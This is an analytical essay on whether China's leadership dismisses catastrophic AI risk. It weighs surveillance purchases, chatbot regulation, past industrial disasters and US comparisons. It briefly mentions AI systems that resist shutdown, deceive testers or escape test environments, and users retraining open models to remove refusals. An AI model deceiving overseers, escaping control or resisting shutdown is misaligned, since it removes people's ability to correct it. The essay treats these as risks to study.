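The left side is the amount of facial-recognition AI that police in prefecture *i* buy in the quarter after the unrest. The term α removes changes that affect the whole country in a given quarter, γ removes lasting differences between prefectures, and X covers local conditions such as income. The coefficient β measures how purchases respond to unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led purchases to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a measure of typical variation.

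A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the economists also used the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but it gives the police no obvious direct reason to buy facial recognition. When they looked only at unrest that local weather helped to explain, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The purchases also seemed to reduce protest. Weather that usually brings out protesters had about a quarter less effect where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as banks and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not reflect better-run local governments. The effect on protest is the less certain part of the study, because two of the four estimates pass only the loosest standard test of statistical significance.

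Beraja and colleagues found that the suppliers gained too. Within two years of their first police contract in a prefecture with recent high unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including products for ordinary commercial customers. The economists do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation, and they could not tell whether growth in facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

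The study is good evidence that the Party benefits from a strong AI industry in ways that most elected governments do not, which makes a voluntary halt less likely. But leaders who feared an AI catastrophe would also have found facial recognition useful, because it poses no risk of escaping human control.

### Would a cruel government also be careless?

The first of two opposing inferences is that a government willing to do what China did in Xinjiang will accept other terrible harms, including an AI catastrophe. This is plausible for some dangers. If an AI system mainly threatened people the Party considers hostile or unimportant, the Party's record gives little reason to expect restraint. Repression can also make accidents more likely, whatever the leaders believe, because an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw has few safe ways to warn the public.

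Leaders who disregard almost everyone else's welfare could still take great care of their own, so the Party's cruelty to other people does not show that it is indifferent to a danger that would include its leaders. The Party detained Uyghurs because it thought this would make its rule safer, whereas an AI system that nobody could stop would threaten its rule.

One objection is that mass repression with AI is itself a catastrophe. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that the usual definition of AI safety wrongly leaves out abuse by governments. Misuse is one route to catastrophic AI risk, and software that helps put people in camps is a strong candidate for such misuse. If we count it, however, the Party is being accused of deliberately causing one kind of AI harm. That is a worse charge than indifference, but it doesn't show how the Party would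 treat an accident or a loss of control.

Surveillance is also weak evidence of how China's leaders viewed such dangers. The Party kept secret political files on citizens and watched them through their workplaces decades before it had AI. It would almost certainly have bought facial recognition whether its leaders thought advanced AI was harmless or very dangerous.

### Would a controlling government fear a machine it could not control?

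One could also infer the opposite, that a Party so preoccupied with control must be unusually afraid of losing control of AI. The Xinjiang app offers some support for this, because it also scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, and a leadership that monitors its own police is unlikely to trust a machine blindly. The May 2023 meeting called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and improve the governance of AI, and told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT made Chinese leaders worry about ideology and the regime's survival as well as about falling behind, and that these worries led to regulation.

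But the leaders were mainly worried about what people might read and say. A chatbot that explains the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is a political problem for the Party, but its operators can still switch it off. Officials could spend years preventing such answers without asking whether a more capable system might resist shutdown.

Surveillance may even make that question less likely to come up, because leaders who trust it could respond to a new danger by buying more AI. ChinaFile inferred from the purchasing notices that the leadership had something close to faith that enough of the right technology could detect and eliminate any threat. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the official magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of public safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025.

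Police departments also come to depend on the facial recognition they buy. Beraja and colleagues found that departments hired fewer officers after acquiring it. In the RAND study *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) warns that the push for AI in policing may create new vulnerabilities even as it removes old ones. Zhao (2026) reports in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* that Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026 and say officers will review whatever it flags. That check weakens if too few officers remain to do the work without the system.

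The Party therefore has a strong motive to fear loss of control, but someone would still have to persuade its leaders that an AI system could turn from a tool of their power into a threat to it. Their experience with surveillance cameras would make that harder to accept.

### The chatbot rules of 2023

The generative AI rules of 2023 show how the Party responds when it considers an AI product politically dangerous. The Cyberspace Administration softened its April draft in July, after scholars and companies objected, and the final rules took effect on August 15. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, was among the companies that lobbied for changes, as Singer and Sheehan describe.

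| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the problem promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment and filing | Required for every service offered to the public | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
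| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the service is not offered to the public in mainland China |

No developer could have met the draft's standard for training data, because nobody can check that billions of web pages are true. The final rules were achievable but still demanding. A public chatbot can influence opinion, so its developer had to pass an assessment and file details with the regulator. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only on August 31, more than five months after its launch. The regulator accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

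Ryan and colleagues explain that a national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to discard any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or undesirable. Developers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

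The standard's largest group of categories covers violations of "core socialist values". A companion set of test questions includes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as an example. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI safety in China means political control, and they are mostly right about this standard. But the list also covers privacy, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and false information, which matter to users as well as to the Party. None of its five main groups deals with loss of control.

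The rules delayed Baidu's product to prevent a political danger. Leaders who had never heard of catastrophic AI risk would have written much the same rules, so the rules are almost no evidence of concern about it. They do show that China was willing to burden its AI companies even while it was trying to catch up with America.

The softening of the draft is less encouraging. Political security is one of the Party's most important goals, yet companies and scholars won concessions within three months by arguing that the draft would hold back development. A rule against a danger that few officials had thought about would have had less support.

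### Could the same tools guard against catastrophe?

Much of this system would help a government worried about catastrophic AI risk. The regulator knows which companies offer chatbots to the public, can block a model's release until it passes a test, and employs people who have spent years examining AI products. It could add questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks to the test bank without a new law. The standard also directs companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts. This could help stop someone seeking instructions for a weapon, but the records this requires would also help the police find dissidents.

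The pass marks would have to change. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot's political mistake usually reaches only one user, so it threatens the Party much less than a viral post does. An occasional failure is tolerable. But instructions for a biological weapon could be disastrous if they reached one person. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer:

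$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Testers also learn little from refusals about what a model can do. A model may refuse to discuss hacking and still be able to break into a computer when it works as an agent. To find out, testers would have to give it realistic tasks and watch what it does, which takes different skills from checking its answers about Tiananmen. If the developer lets anyone download the model, users can retrain it to stop refusing.

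The most serious gap is the exemption for models that companies do not offer to the public. The exemption makes sense in a censorship rule, because a model that only its developers can use will not spread forbidden ideas. But a developer could lose control of such a model before the regulator had any reason to test it. Some later Chinese frameworks address loss of control, but a regulator relying on the 2023 rules alone might not examine a dangerous system until the company asked permission to release it.

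## How has a state that puts development first treated other dangerous technologies?

Even with good rules, a regulator can't act on a failure it hasn't heard about. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thought that Chinese regulators often would not hear about failures. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, May 2023) made the strongest case linking development-first politics to catastrophe, because it relied on how China had handled dangerous technologies in the past. The accidents Drexel and Kelley had in mind were new pathogens, cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets, and trading algorithms that crash a market. They left aside the fear of superhuman AI.

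### The argument from China's record

Drexel and Kelley call China's push towards its 2030 goal a "feverish sprint", and they think a challenger usually accepts more risk than the country it is trying to overtake. Public optimism about AI removes one possible restraint. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four out of five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

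Drexel and Kelley blame this optimism on censorship. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, the accident got wide coverage and state legislators began work on new safety rules. In China, they argue, censors suppress such stories, so the public cannot demand reform and business owners learn that carelessness has few consequences for them. They call the result "disaster amnesia". In an emergency, local officials risk their careers by reporting bad news, so they hide it, and their superiors find out once the problem is much larger.

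The essay's examples go back to Mao Zedong:

| Disaster | Toll, according to Drexel and Kelley | What they think went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Famine after the Great Leap Forward, 1959 to 1961 | About 30 million deaths | A rush to industrialise; officials covered up the early signs |
| Contaminated blood, 1990s | At least 1 million HIV infections | Local officials suppressed reports for years, and many won promotion |
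| Rocket crash into a town, 1996 | Unknown | A rush into the satellite launch business |
| SARS outbreak, 2002 | 774 deaths worldwide | A cover-up of about four months |

They are also not reassured by China's AI regulations or its lag behind American developers. They think the rules mainly keep companies obedient and information under control, and that Chinese engineers could copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, both doubted that the Chinese researchers who warned about AI had much influence. That judgement was soon out of date, since by August 2024 Sheehan found that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities.

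Drexel repeated the argument with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security officials. They call the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. Their summary attributes that likelihood to the Party's efforts to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. They define a catastrophe as an event that needs the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". Under that definition, a government that handles emergencies badly will have more catastrophes even if it has no more accidents than anyone else.

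Neither version compares China much with other countries. Drexel and Kelley list Chinese disasters without asking how often similar ones happen elsewhere. Their three examples of how an AI calamity might look all began outside China: the 2010 "flash crash" in American markets, an experiment in which drug researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons, and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world. The famine shows how deadly concealment can be, but the more recent cases are a fairer test because Mao's China was very different from Xi's.

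### Wenzhou, Tianjin and Wuhan

On July 23, 2011, two trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing forty people. Lightning had blown a fuse in a signal unit, which should have failed safely by showing the track as occupied. Instead, the control centre's screen showed an empty track where a high-speed train was standing, and a dispatcher let the next train proceed. According to Railway Gazette's account of the official inquiry, the first train reappeared on the screen less than a minute before the collision.

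Much of the story fits Drexel and Kelley's argument. Railway managers had been in a hurry for years. *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (Tu and Livingston, 2011) reports that a German expert asked for two to three months of driver training for China's first 350 km/h line, between Beijing and Tianjin, and managers cut it to ten days. After the crash, workers buried wreckage at the site, and propaganda officials reportedly told journalists not to look into the causes. The inquiry's report came out late. It blamed 54 officials and managers, including a former minister already in detention and a company head who had died, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011).

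But the evidence is against Drexel and Kelley's further claim that the reforms after Wenzhou had little effect on public safety. According to Yang and Cao's *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (2012), the government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly. It slowed the trains, ordered more safety checks and reviewed its construction plans. It also cut railway construction spending for 2012 by about 15%, partly because of the railway ministry's debts. New safety regulations followed in 2014, and a revised railway law in 2015. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* describes the current routine, in which a test train checks each line before the first passengers travel and maintenance crews get four hours every night. The network has since grown to several times its 2011 length without another crash that killed many people.

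The public did not forget at once, either. Weibo users spread the news of the burial faster than censors could stop them. SHINE's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* reported that the inquiry itself criticised the ministry because it "did not issue information in time". But Drexel and Kelley argue that a similar outcry is less likely now because the media are much less free under Xi.

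The Tianjin explosion, which happened under Xi, supports them better. On August 12, 2015, chemicals in a warehouse at the city's port caught fire and set off about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The disaster killed 165 people, 99 of them firefighters, and another eight were never found. The warehouse company had stored the chemicals illegally, and Chemistry World reported that few people knew what was inside. Within days the Party's anti-corruption agency was investigating the head of the national work safety regulator, who had earlier been a vice-mayor of Tianjin. According to Reuters' *Chinese Government Releases Report on Tianjin Blast* (2016), Xi had vowed that the authorities would learn lessons "paid for with blood". Investigators named 123 people as responsible, five of them officials at ministerial level, according to Xinhua's *Tianjin blast probe suggests action against 123 people*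 (2016). Any lessons Beijing learned did not prevent an explosion at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province that killed 78 people in March 2019, though one later accident can't prove that the reforms failed.

In the early weeks of Covid-19, local officials did almost exactly what Drexel and Kelley describe. Doctors in Wuhan saw the first cases in December 2019. Police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, on January 3 for warning his colleagues, and the government did not acknowledge that the virus spread between people until January 20. According to Drexel and Kelley, seven million people had left the city by then. China had spent $850 million on public health systems after SARS to prevent another cover-up, but Wuhan officials reportedly kept early cases out of the reporting network.

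### Aircraft, reactors and embryos

Chinese airlines were among the more dangerous in the world in the early 1990s. In June 1994 a China Northwest Airlines jet broke up near Xi'an because mechanics had wired its autopilot wrongly, and all 160 people on board died. Over the next two decades regulators adopted international standards, took advice from American officials and Boeing, and made airlines analyse recorder data from routine flights. In 2007, worried that the industry was growing too fast to stay safe, they stopped approving new airlines for about three years. Between August 2010 and March 2022 no Chinese airliner had a fatal crash, although passenger traffic grew enormously.

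The run ended when a China Eastern jet crashed in Guangxi, killing 132 people. Three years later, investigators had still not published the cause. Chinese aviation had become very safe while remaining secretive, which Drexel and Kelley's argument would not lead us to expect. This was probably because regulators can learn from flight data that the public never sees. Foreign manufacturers and regulators were also watching, and passengers could refuse to fly.

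The government slowed its nuclear expansion before China had an accident of its own. In early 2011 the country had 10.8 gigawatts of reactors and an official plan for 40 by 2020, but industry groups and friendly officials were suggesting 70, 86 or more than 100. The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on March 11, and within a week the State Council had stopped approving new plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. Tu and Livingston welcomed the halt but feared that supporters of nuclear power would soon regain their influence, since China's political system had few checks on them. Approvals resumed in October 2012, at first only for a few coastal plants with newer designs. At the end of 2020 China had about 50 gigawatts, more than the official plan but much less than supporters had suggested.

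Other countries reacted more strongly. Japan halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany eventually closed all 17 of its existing ones (CNAS 2025). China paused approvals for about 19 months and kept working on many reactors already under construction. But no Chinese reactor had failed, so leaders who gave no weight to rare, large accidents would have had little reason to pause approvals at all.

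In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. The announcement drew some praise in China at first, then international condemnation, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China's new Civil Code, in force from 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. An amendment to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Drexel and Kelley say that new legislation still leaves loopholes for similar experiments. They may be right about some private clinics and laboratories, but the state did criminalize a practice that had been forbidden only by a guideline nobody enforced.

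### What makes a correction stick

In most of these cases, the government tightened its rules after a disaster it could not hide, then continued with the technology. Yang and Cao expected the Wenzhou train crash to leave the long-term railway plan intact, and it did. Other governments also tend to wait for a disaster. Chatham House (2026), the British think tank, observes that durable regulation rarely comes from foresight alone, and cites the nuclear safety agreements that followed Chernobyl.

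The corrections worked best where a central regulator dealt with a few large operators. One ministry ran the railways, and a handful of state companies ran the reactors. Dangerous chemicals, by contrast, are kept in thousands of warehouses and factories, overseen by local officials who want the tax revenue and sometimes take bribes. Only a few Chinese companies can train a frontier AI model, so Beijing could supervise them much as it supervises reactor operators. Controlling the use of openly published models, however, is more like regulating chemicals, because the models can be used in so many places.

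### Indifference and failure

Drexel and Kelley mention China's "blithe attitude" and its "crisis mismanagement" in the same sentence, but only the first implies indifference to danger, since leaders who mismanage a crisis may be very worried about it.

China's response to Covid-19 involved concealment and rigid, often brutal enforcement, but its leaders gave a great deal of weight to the danger. They had paid for a disease-reporting network, which they would hardly have done if they were indifferent to epidemics, though officials in Wuhan bypassed it. Once the leadership accepted that the virus was spreading, it locked down a city of 11 million people and kept strict controls across the country for almost three years, despite the great harm to growth and personal freedom. Its motive may have been to protect its reputation as much as the public.

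Severe punishment can make concealment worse. When investigators hold 123 people responsible for an explosion, other officials learn that an accident could end their careers. Some will inspect their warehouses more carefully, but others will work harder to hide hazards.

Deaths from a concealed accident are just as bad whether the country's leaders didn't care or didn't know, but the difference affects what outsiders can do. Indifferent leaders would ignore evidence from abroad that an AI system was dangerous, but leaders whose own officials hide things from them might find it especially useful because it doesn't pass through those officials.

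### A danger that allows no second try

China could revise its signalling rules after the Wenzhou train crash killed 40 people, but better rules would come too late if operators permanently lost control of a very capable AI system, or if someone used AI to release a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people.

The nuclear halt is the most encouraging precedent, because Chinese leaders acted after an accident in another country. They could do the same with AI if a serious but limited failure, in China or abroad, came before a catastrophic one. Aviation is also encouraging, because its regulators learned from hard landings and faulty instruments as well as from crashes. AI developers can likewise learn from a model that deceives its testers or breaks out of a test environment, if somebody reports it.

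Concealment matters most here. Suppose ten warning incidents come before a catastrophe, and each has an independent 30% chance of being reported to the top leadership. The chance that the leadership hears of at least one is about 97%. If officials and companies hide enough to cut each incident's chance to 5%, that figure falls to about 40%. In practice it would probably be lower still, because the fear that keeps one official quiet tends to keep others quiet too.

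## Would a government that feared AI catastrophe have looked any different?

Like Drexel and Kelley, writers who cited China's slogans, military contracts, AI spending and surveillance seldom compared China with other countries. Such evidence shows unusual carelessness only if a government that took catastrophe seriously would have done less of these things. The United States is the obvious comparison.

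### "Hand-wringing about safety"

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), also shows him comparing AI to the steam engine, as China's economic planners have done, and warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off. Near the end he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

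Three weeks earlier, Ding Xuexiang had said in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. The two speeches are weak evidence that China's government was more worried than America's, because both men had diplomatic motives. Vance wanted European governments to go easier on American technology companies. He also argued that big companies ask for safety rules that protect them from competitors, and a person can believe that and still fear an AI catastrophe.

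The closest American counterpart to the development-first slogan is the opening of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan tells officials to remove regulations that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal AI money, and to encourage a "try-first" culture in industry. But it also says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme on interpretability and control, tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and a rule requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

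These passages resemble the safety sections of China's 2017 plan. The White House attached no budget to the research, and said it wanted more predictable AI so that the armed forces could use it more fully. Its plan does not explicitly discuss loss of control. A reader could cite the plan's first page as evidence that Washington doesn't care about danger, or the page on DNA as evidence that it does.

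Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American writers had drawn much the same conclusion from Chinese slogans.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States also mixes civilian and military technology, and Chinese strategists thought it did so more completely than any other country. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). Their combined ceiling of $800 million is more than the $535.5 million of PLA contracts with disclosed values that McFaul and colleagues found for 2023 and 2024. However, the Pentagon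 may spend less than the ceiling, and the Chinese figure excludes the PLA's secret contracts.

The Action Plan also proposed turning the country's senior military colleges into AI research hubs and making agreements to give the military priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency. If either proposal had appeared in a Chinese document, American officials would probably have cited it as military-civil fusion. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon's AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The military had also wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to government records reported by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

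The PLA's requests for decision support mostly described prototypes, while the United States has used such a system in a large war. The Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran with its help in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026).

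Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, said militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. Probasco and colleagues feared that Chinese commanders would rely too heavily on machine advice. The Iran war is better evidence of that danger than any request for proposals, so if the PLA's prototypes are a sign of recklessness, Maven is a stronger one.

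Even so, Maven is weak evidence of how Washington regards a catastrophe. A government that is careless with the lives of foreign civilians can still be very careful about nuclear war. The United States promised human control over nuclear decisions two years before China did.

### Private billions and purchased data

Four American companies planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures include some spending on things besides AI. In Paris, Vance had cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028.

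This is private money, so comparing it with Chinese government research spending would repeat the mistake behind the $70 billion figure. It reflects what companies and their investors expect to earn. The government's attitude appears in its own actions, such as the Action Plan's proposals to speed up permits and open federal land to data centres. The Pentagon's AI funding requests also rose, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

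The American and Chinese governments both have reason to welcome investment on this scale, whatever they think about catastrophe. The state provides a larger share of the money in China than in America, where markets supply most of it, but that difference comes from their economic systems.

American agencies also buy surveillance technology and personal data. The Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that the government could now buy tracking data it could never have forced people to provide. In a 2021 Government Accountability Office survey, 20 of the 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement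 officers said they owned or used facial recognition.

American use of facial recognition does not resemble China's detention of Uyghurs. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. He sued, and the settlement stopped the city's police from making arrests based on a software match alone. A Uyghur whom the Xinjiang platform flagged by mistake had no such remedy. But if buying facial recognition showed that China's government was unconcerned about losing control of AI, the FBI's purchases would show the same about the American government.

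### A company that refused the Pentagon

The two countries differ most in what happens when somebody refuses a state demand. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

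Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government could not use national security as a "blank check" to punish its critics (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case. By then the Pentagon had made plans to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads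 off Anthropic by October*).

A Chinese company could not fight the PLA like this. Didi resisted the internet regulator quietly, and no Chinese court is likely to overrule the Party's leaders on national security. The American press is also much freer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news site The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and won their release. A Chinese newspaper has no comparable way to obtain the PLA's secret contracts.

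These differences affect whether the public hears of a dangerous AI system and whether a company can insist on a limit its government dislikes. They are good reasons to expect more warning of failures in America, but they don't show what the leaders of either country believe. The Party's power over companies could help or harm safety. Frightened leaders could stop a laboratory as abruptly as regulators stopped Ant's share offering, but leaders could also order a laboratory to remove its safeguards, and no judge would block them.

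The dispute counts against the view that only China dismisses AI risk. Punishing a company for keeping its safeguards comes closer to an order to drop safety tests than any of the four Chinese indicators does. However, the safeguards restricted how the military could use Claude and didn't involve testing. The Pentagon's worry about an unexpected shutdown was also about reliability, though it could lead officials to prefer systems that are harder to stop.

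### Perhaps neither government cared

A critic of China could accept all of this and answer that the US and Chinese governments were both dismissive. There is evidence of this in Washington, where Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reported. If Washington gave catastrophe no weight, Beijing's similar behaviour is no defence, and the danger is greater if both governments were careless.

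The reply also shows a limit of the comparison. To learn whether the four indicators go with indifference, we need to look at governments that did worry, and the Biden administration is the best available case. After ChatGPT appeared, some of its key members became increasingly concerned about AGI, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Many of the same people concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from reaching AGI first. The administration restricted chip exports and asked for more money for military AI. It feared powerful AI partly because someone else might have it, and that fear intensified the race.

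British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned in an October 2023 speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and the next month his government launched an institute to test frontier models. But he said in the same speech that he would not rush to regulate AI, and that October his policing minister urged police forces to double their use of facial recognition searches.

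Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, in January 2025. American policy on AI safety changed abruptly, yet military contracts grew, data centres multiplied and police kept their facial recognition. Of the four indicators, only the slogans changed much. Each administration in Washington writes its own slogans, so there they may be somewhat better evidence of a government's attitude to AI risk than the other three indicators. The Chinese slogan is weaker evidence because it is older than the debate about AI catastrophe.

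The same pattern appears inside the industry. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which now builds some of the world's most capable models and accepted a Pentagon contract. The four indicators show that a government or company wants AI. They do not show whether it also fears a catastrophe, unless that fear is strong enough to make it give something up.

### How four weak clues add up

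Supporters of the risk-dismissive claim can answer that even weak clues become convincing when there are enough of them. This is sometimes true, and a calculation shows when. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose someone begins with even odds between two explanations, that Chinese leaders dismissed catastrophic AI risk or that they took it seriously but ranked it below national strength. Suppose also that each of the four indicators has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of dismissal. If the four are independent, their ratios multiply:

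$$1.2^4 \approx 2.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.07}{1 + 2.07} \approx 67\%$$

A rise from 50% to 67% is worth having. But the ratios multiply only if each indicator adds new information once we know the earlier ones. If the slogan, the military contracts, the spending and the surveillance all result from one wish for growth and power, then someone who has seen the first already expects the rest. Four such indicators count as little more than one:

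$$\frac{1.2}{1 + 1.2} \approx 55\%$$

The right figure is probably between these extremes. If the first indicator has a ratio of 1.2 and each of the others contributes a further ratio of only 1.05, the result is about 58%.

Now suppose an observer learns of a measure that is four times as likely if the leaders took the danger seriously as it is if they dismissed it, a ratio of 1 to 4. The probability of dismissal falls from 67% to 34%, or from 55% to 23%. One good piece of evidence outweighs all four weak ones, even when we treat them as independent. Other ratios give different answers:

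| Ratio for each indicator | Four independent indicators | Four that count as one | Independent, after the 1-to-4 observation | Counted as one, after the 1-to-4 observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 67% | 55% | 34% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 60% | 56% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 94% | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 99% | 75% | 95% | 43% |

A reader who thinks that each indicator is twice as likely under dismissive leaders, and that the four are independent, will be 94% sure of dismissal and still 80% sure after the contrary evidence. This result depends on both assumptions. If the indicators are independent, the contrary evidence brings the probability of dismissal below 50% only if each indicator is less than about 1.41 times (the fourth root of 4) as likely under dismissive leaders. If the four count as one indicator, it would have to be more than 4 times as likely under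 dismissive leaders to keep the probability above 50%.

The American and British governments showed real concern about AI catastrophe and still bought military AI and facial recognition. That is a reason to keep the ratios near 1, and the indicators' common motive is a reason not to multiply them. The indicators are still strong evidence that China was not ready to halt AI.

### Evidence that costs something

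Better evidence would come from measures that a government indifferent to catastrophe would seldom pay for. Four kinds would help most:

- The state requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and a failed test blocks release or further use inside the company.
- Officials delay a model that they badly want, and accept the loss of money or military advantage.
- The state funds research on preventing catastrophe, in amounts that are more than a token beside its spending on making AI more capable.
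- Regulators punish a favoured company for a safety failure when it has given no political offence.

A binding test is weak evidence that a government fears AI catastrophe if its questions mainly concern politics, as they do in the standard for Chinese chatbots. It would be stronger evidence if it covered models that only their developers use. The American Action Plan calls for testing frontier models "in partnership with" their developers but does not require them to take part. Its rule on DNA orders is closer to binding, because the White House wanted enforcement, not just a promise from each institution.

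Costly delay is probably the hardest of the four to fake, but outsiders can easily misread it. A laboratory may hold back a model because it lacks chips, then describe the delay as caution. The evidence is much stronger if officials cite a specific danger beforehand and the developer releases the model once it has fixed the problem. Enforcement can also be misread, since a fine for monopoly, like Alibaba's, is not evidence of concern about safety.

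Research funding is the easiest evidence to misjudge. Interpretability research can make a model safer, but it can also help a company sell the model to a hospital or an army, so a government may fund it without fearing catastrophe. Funding research on how to shut down a system that resists its operators would be stronger evidence of that fear, because few customers would pay for such work.

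## What has China done about catastrophic AI risk since 2023?

Since 2023, Chinese leaders have talked about catastrophic AI risk more often and in more detail, and the state has backed several bodies that study it. But they have given up very little to reduce that risk. In September 2026, the internet regulator named loss of control as a core risk of AI, and that same month the government dismissed American calls to slow AI down.

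### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi demanded that AI remain under human control, but most of the short text is about other matters. He asked countries to give development and security equal weight, to respect each other's sovereignty, and to stop terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. He also opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion in other countries.

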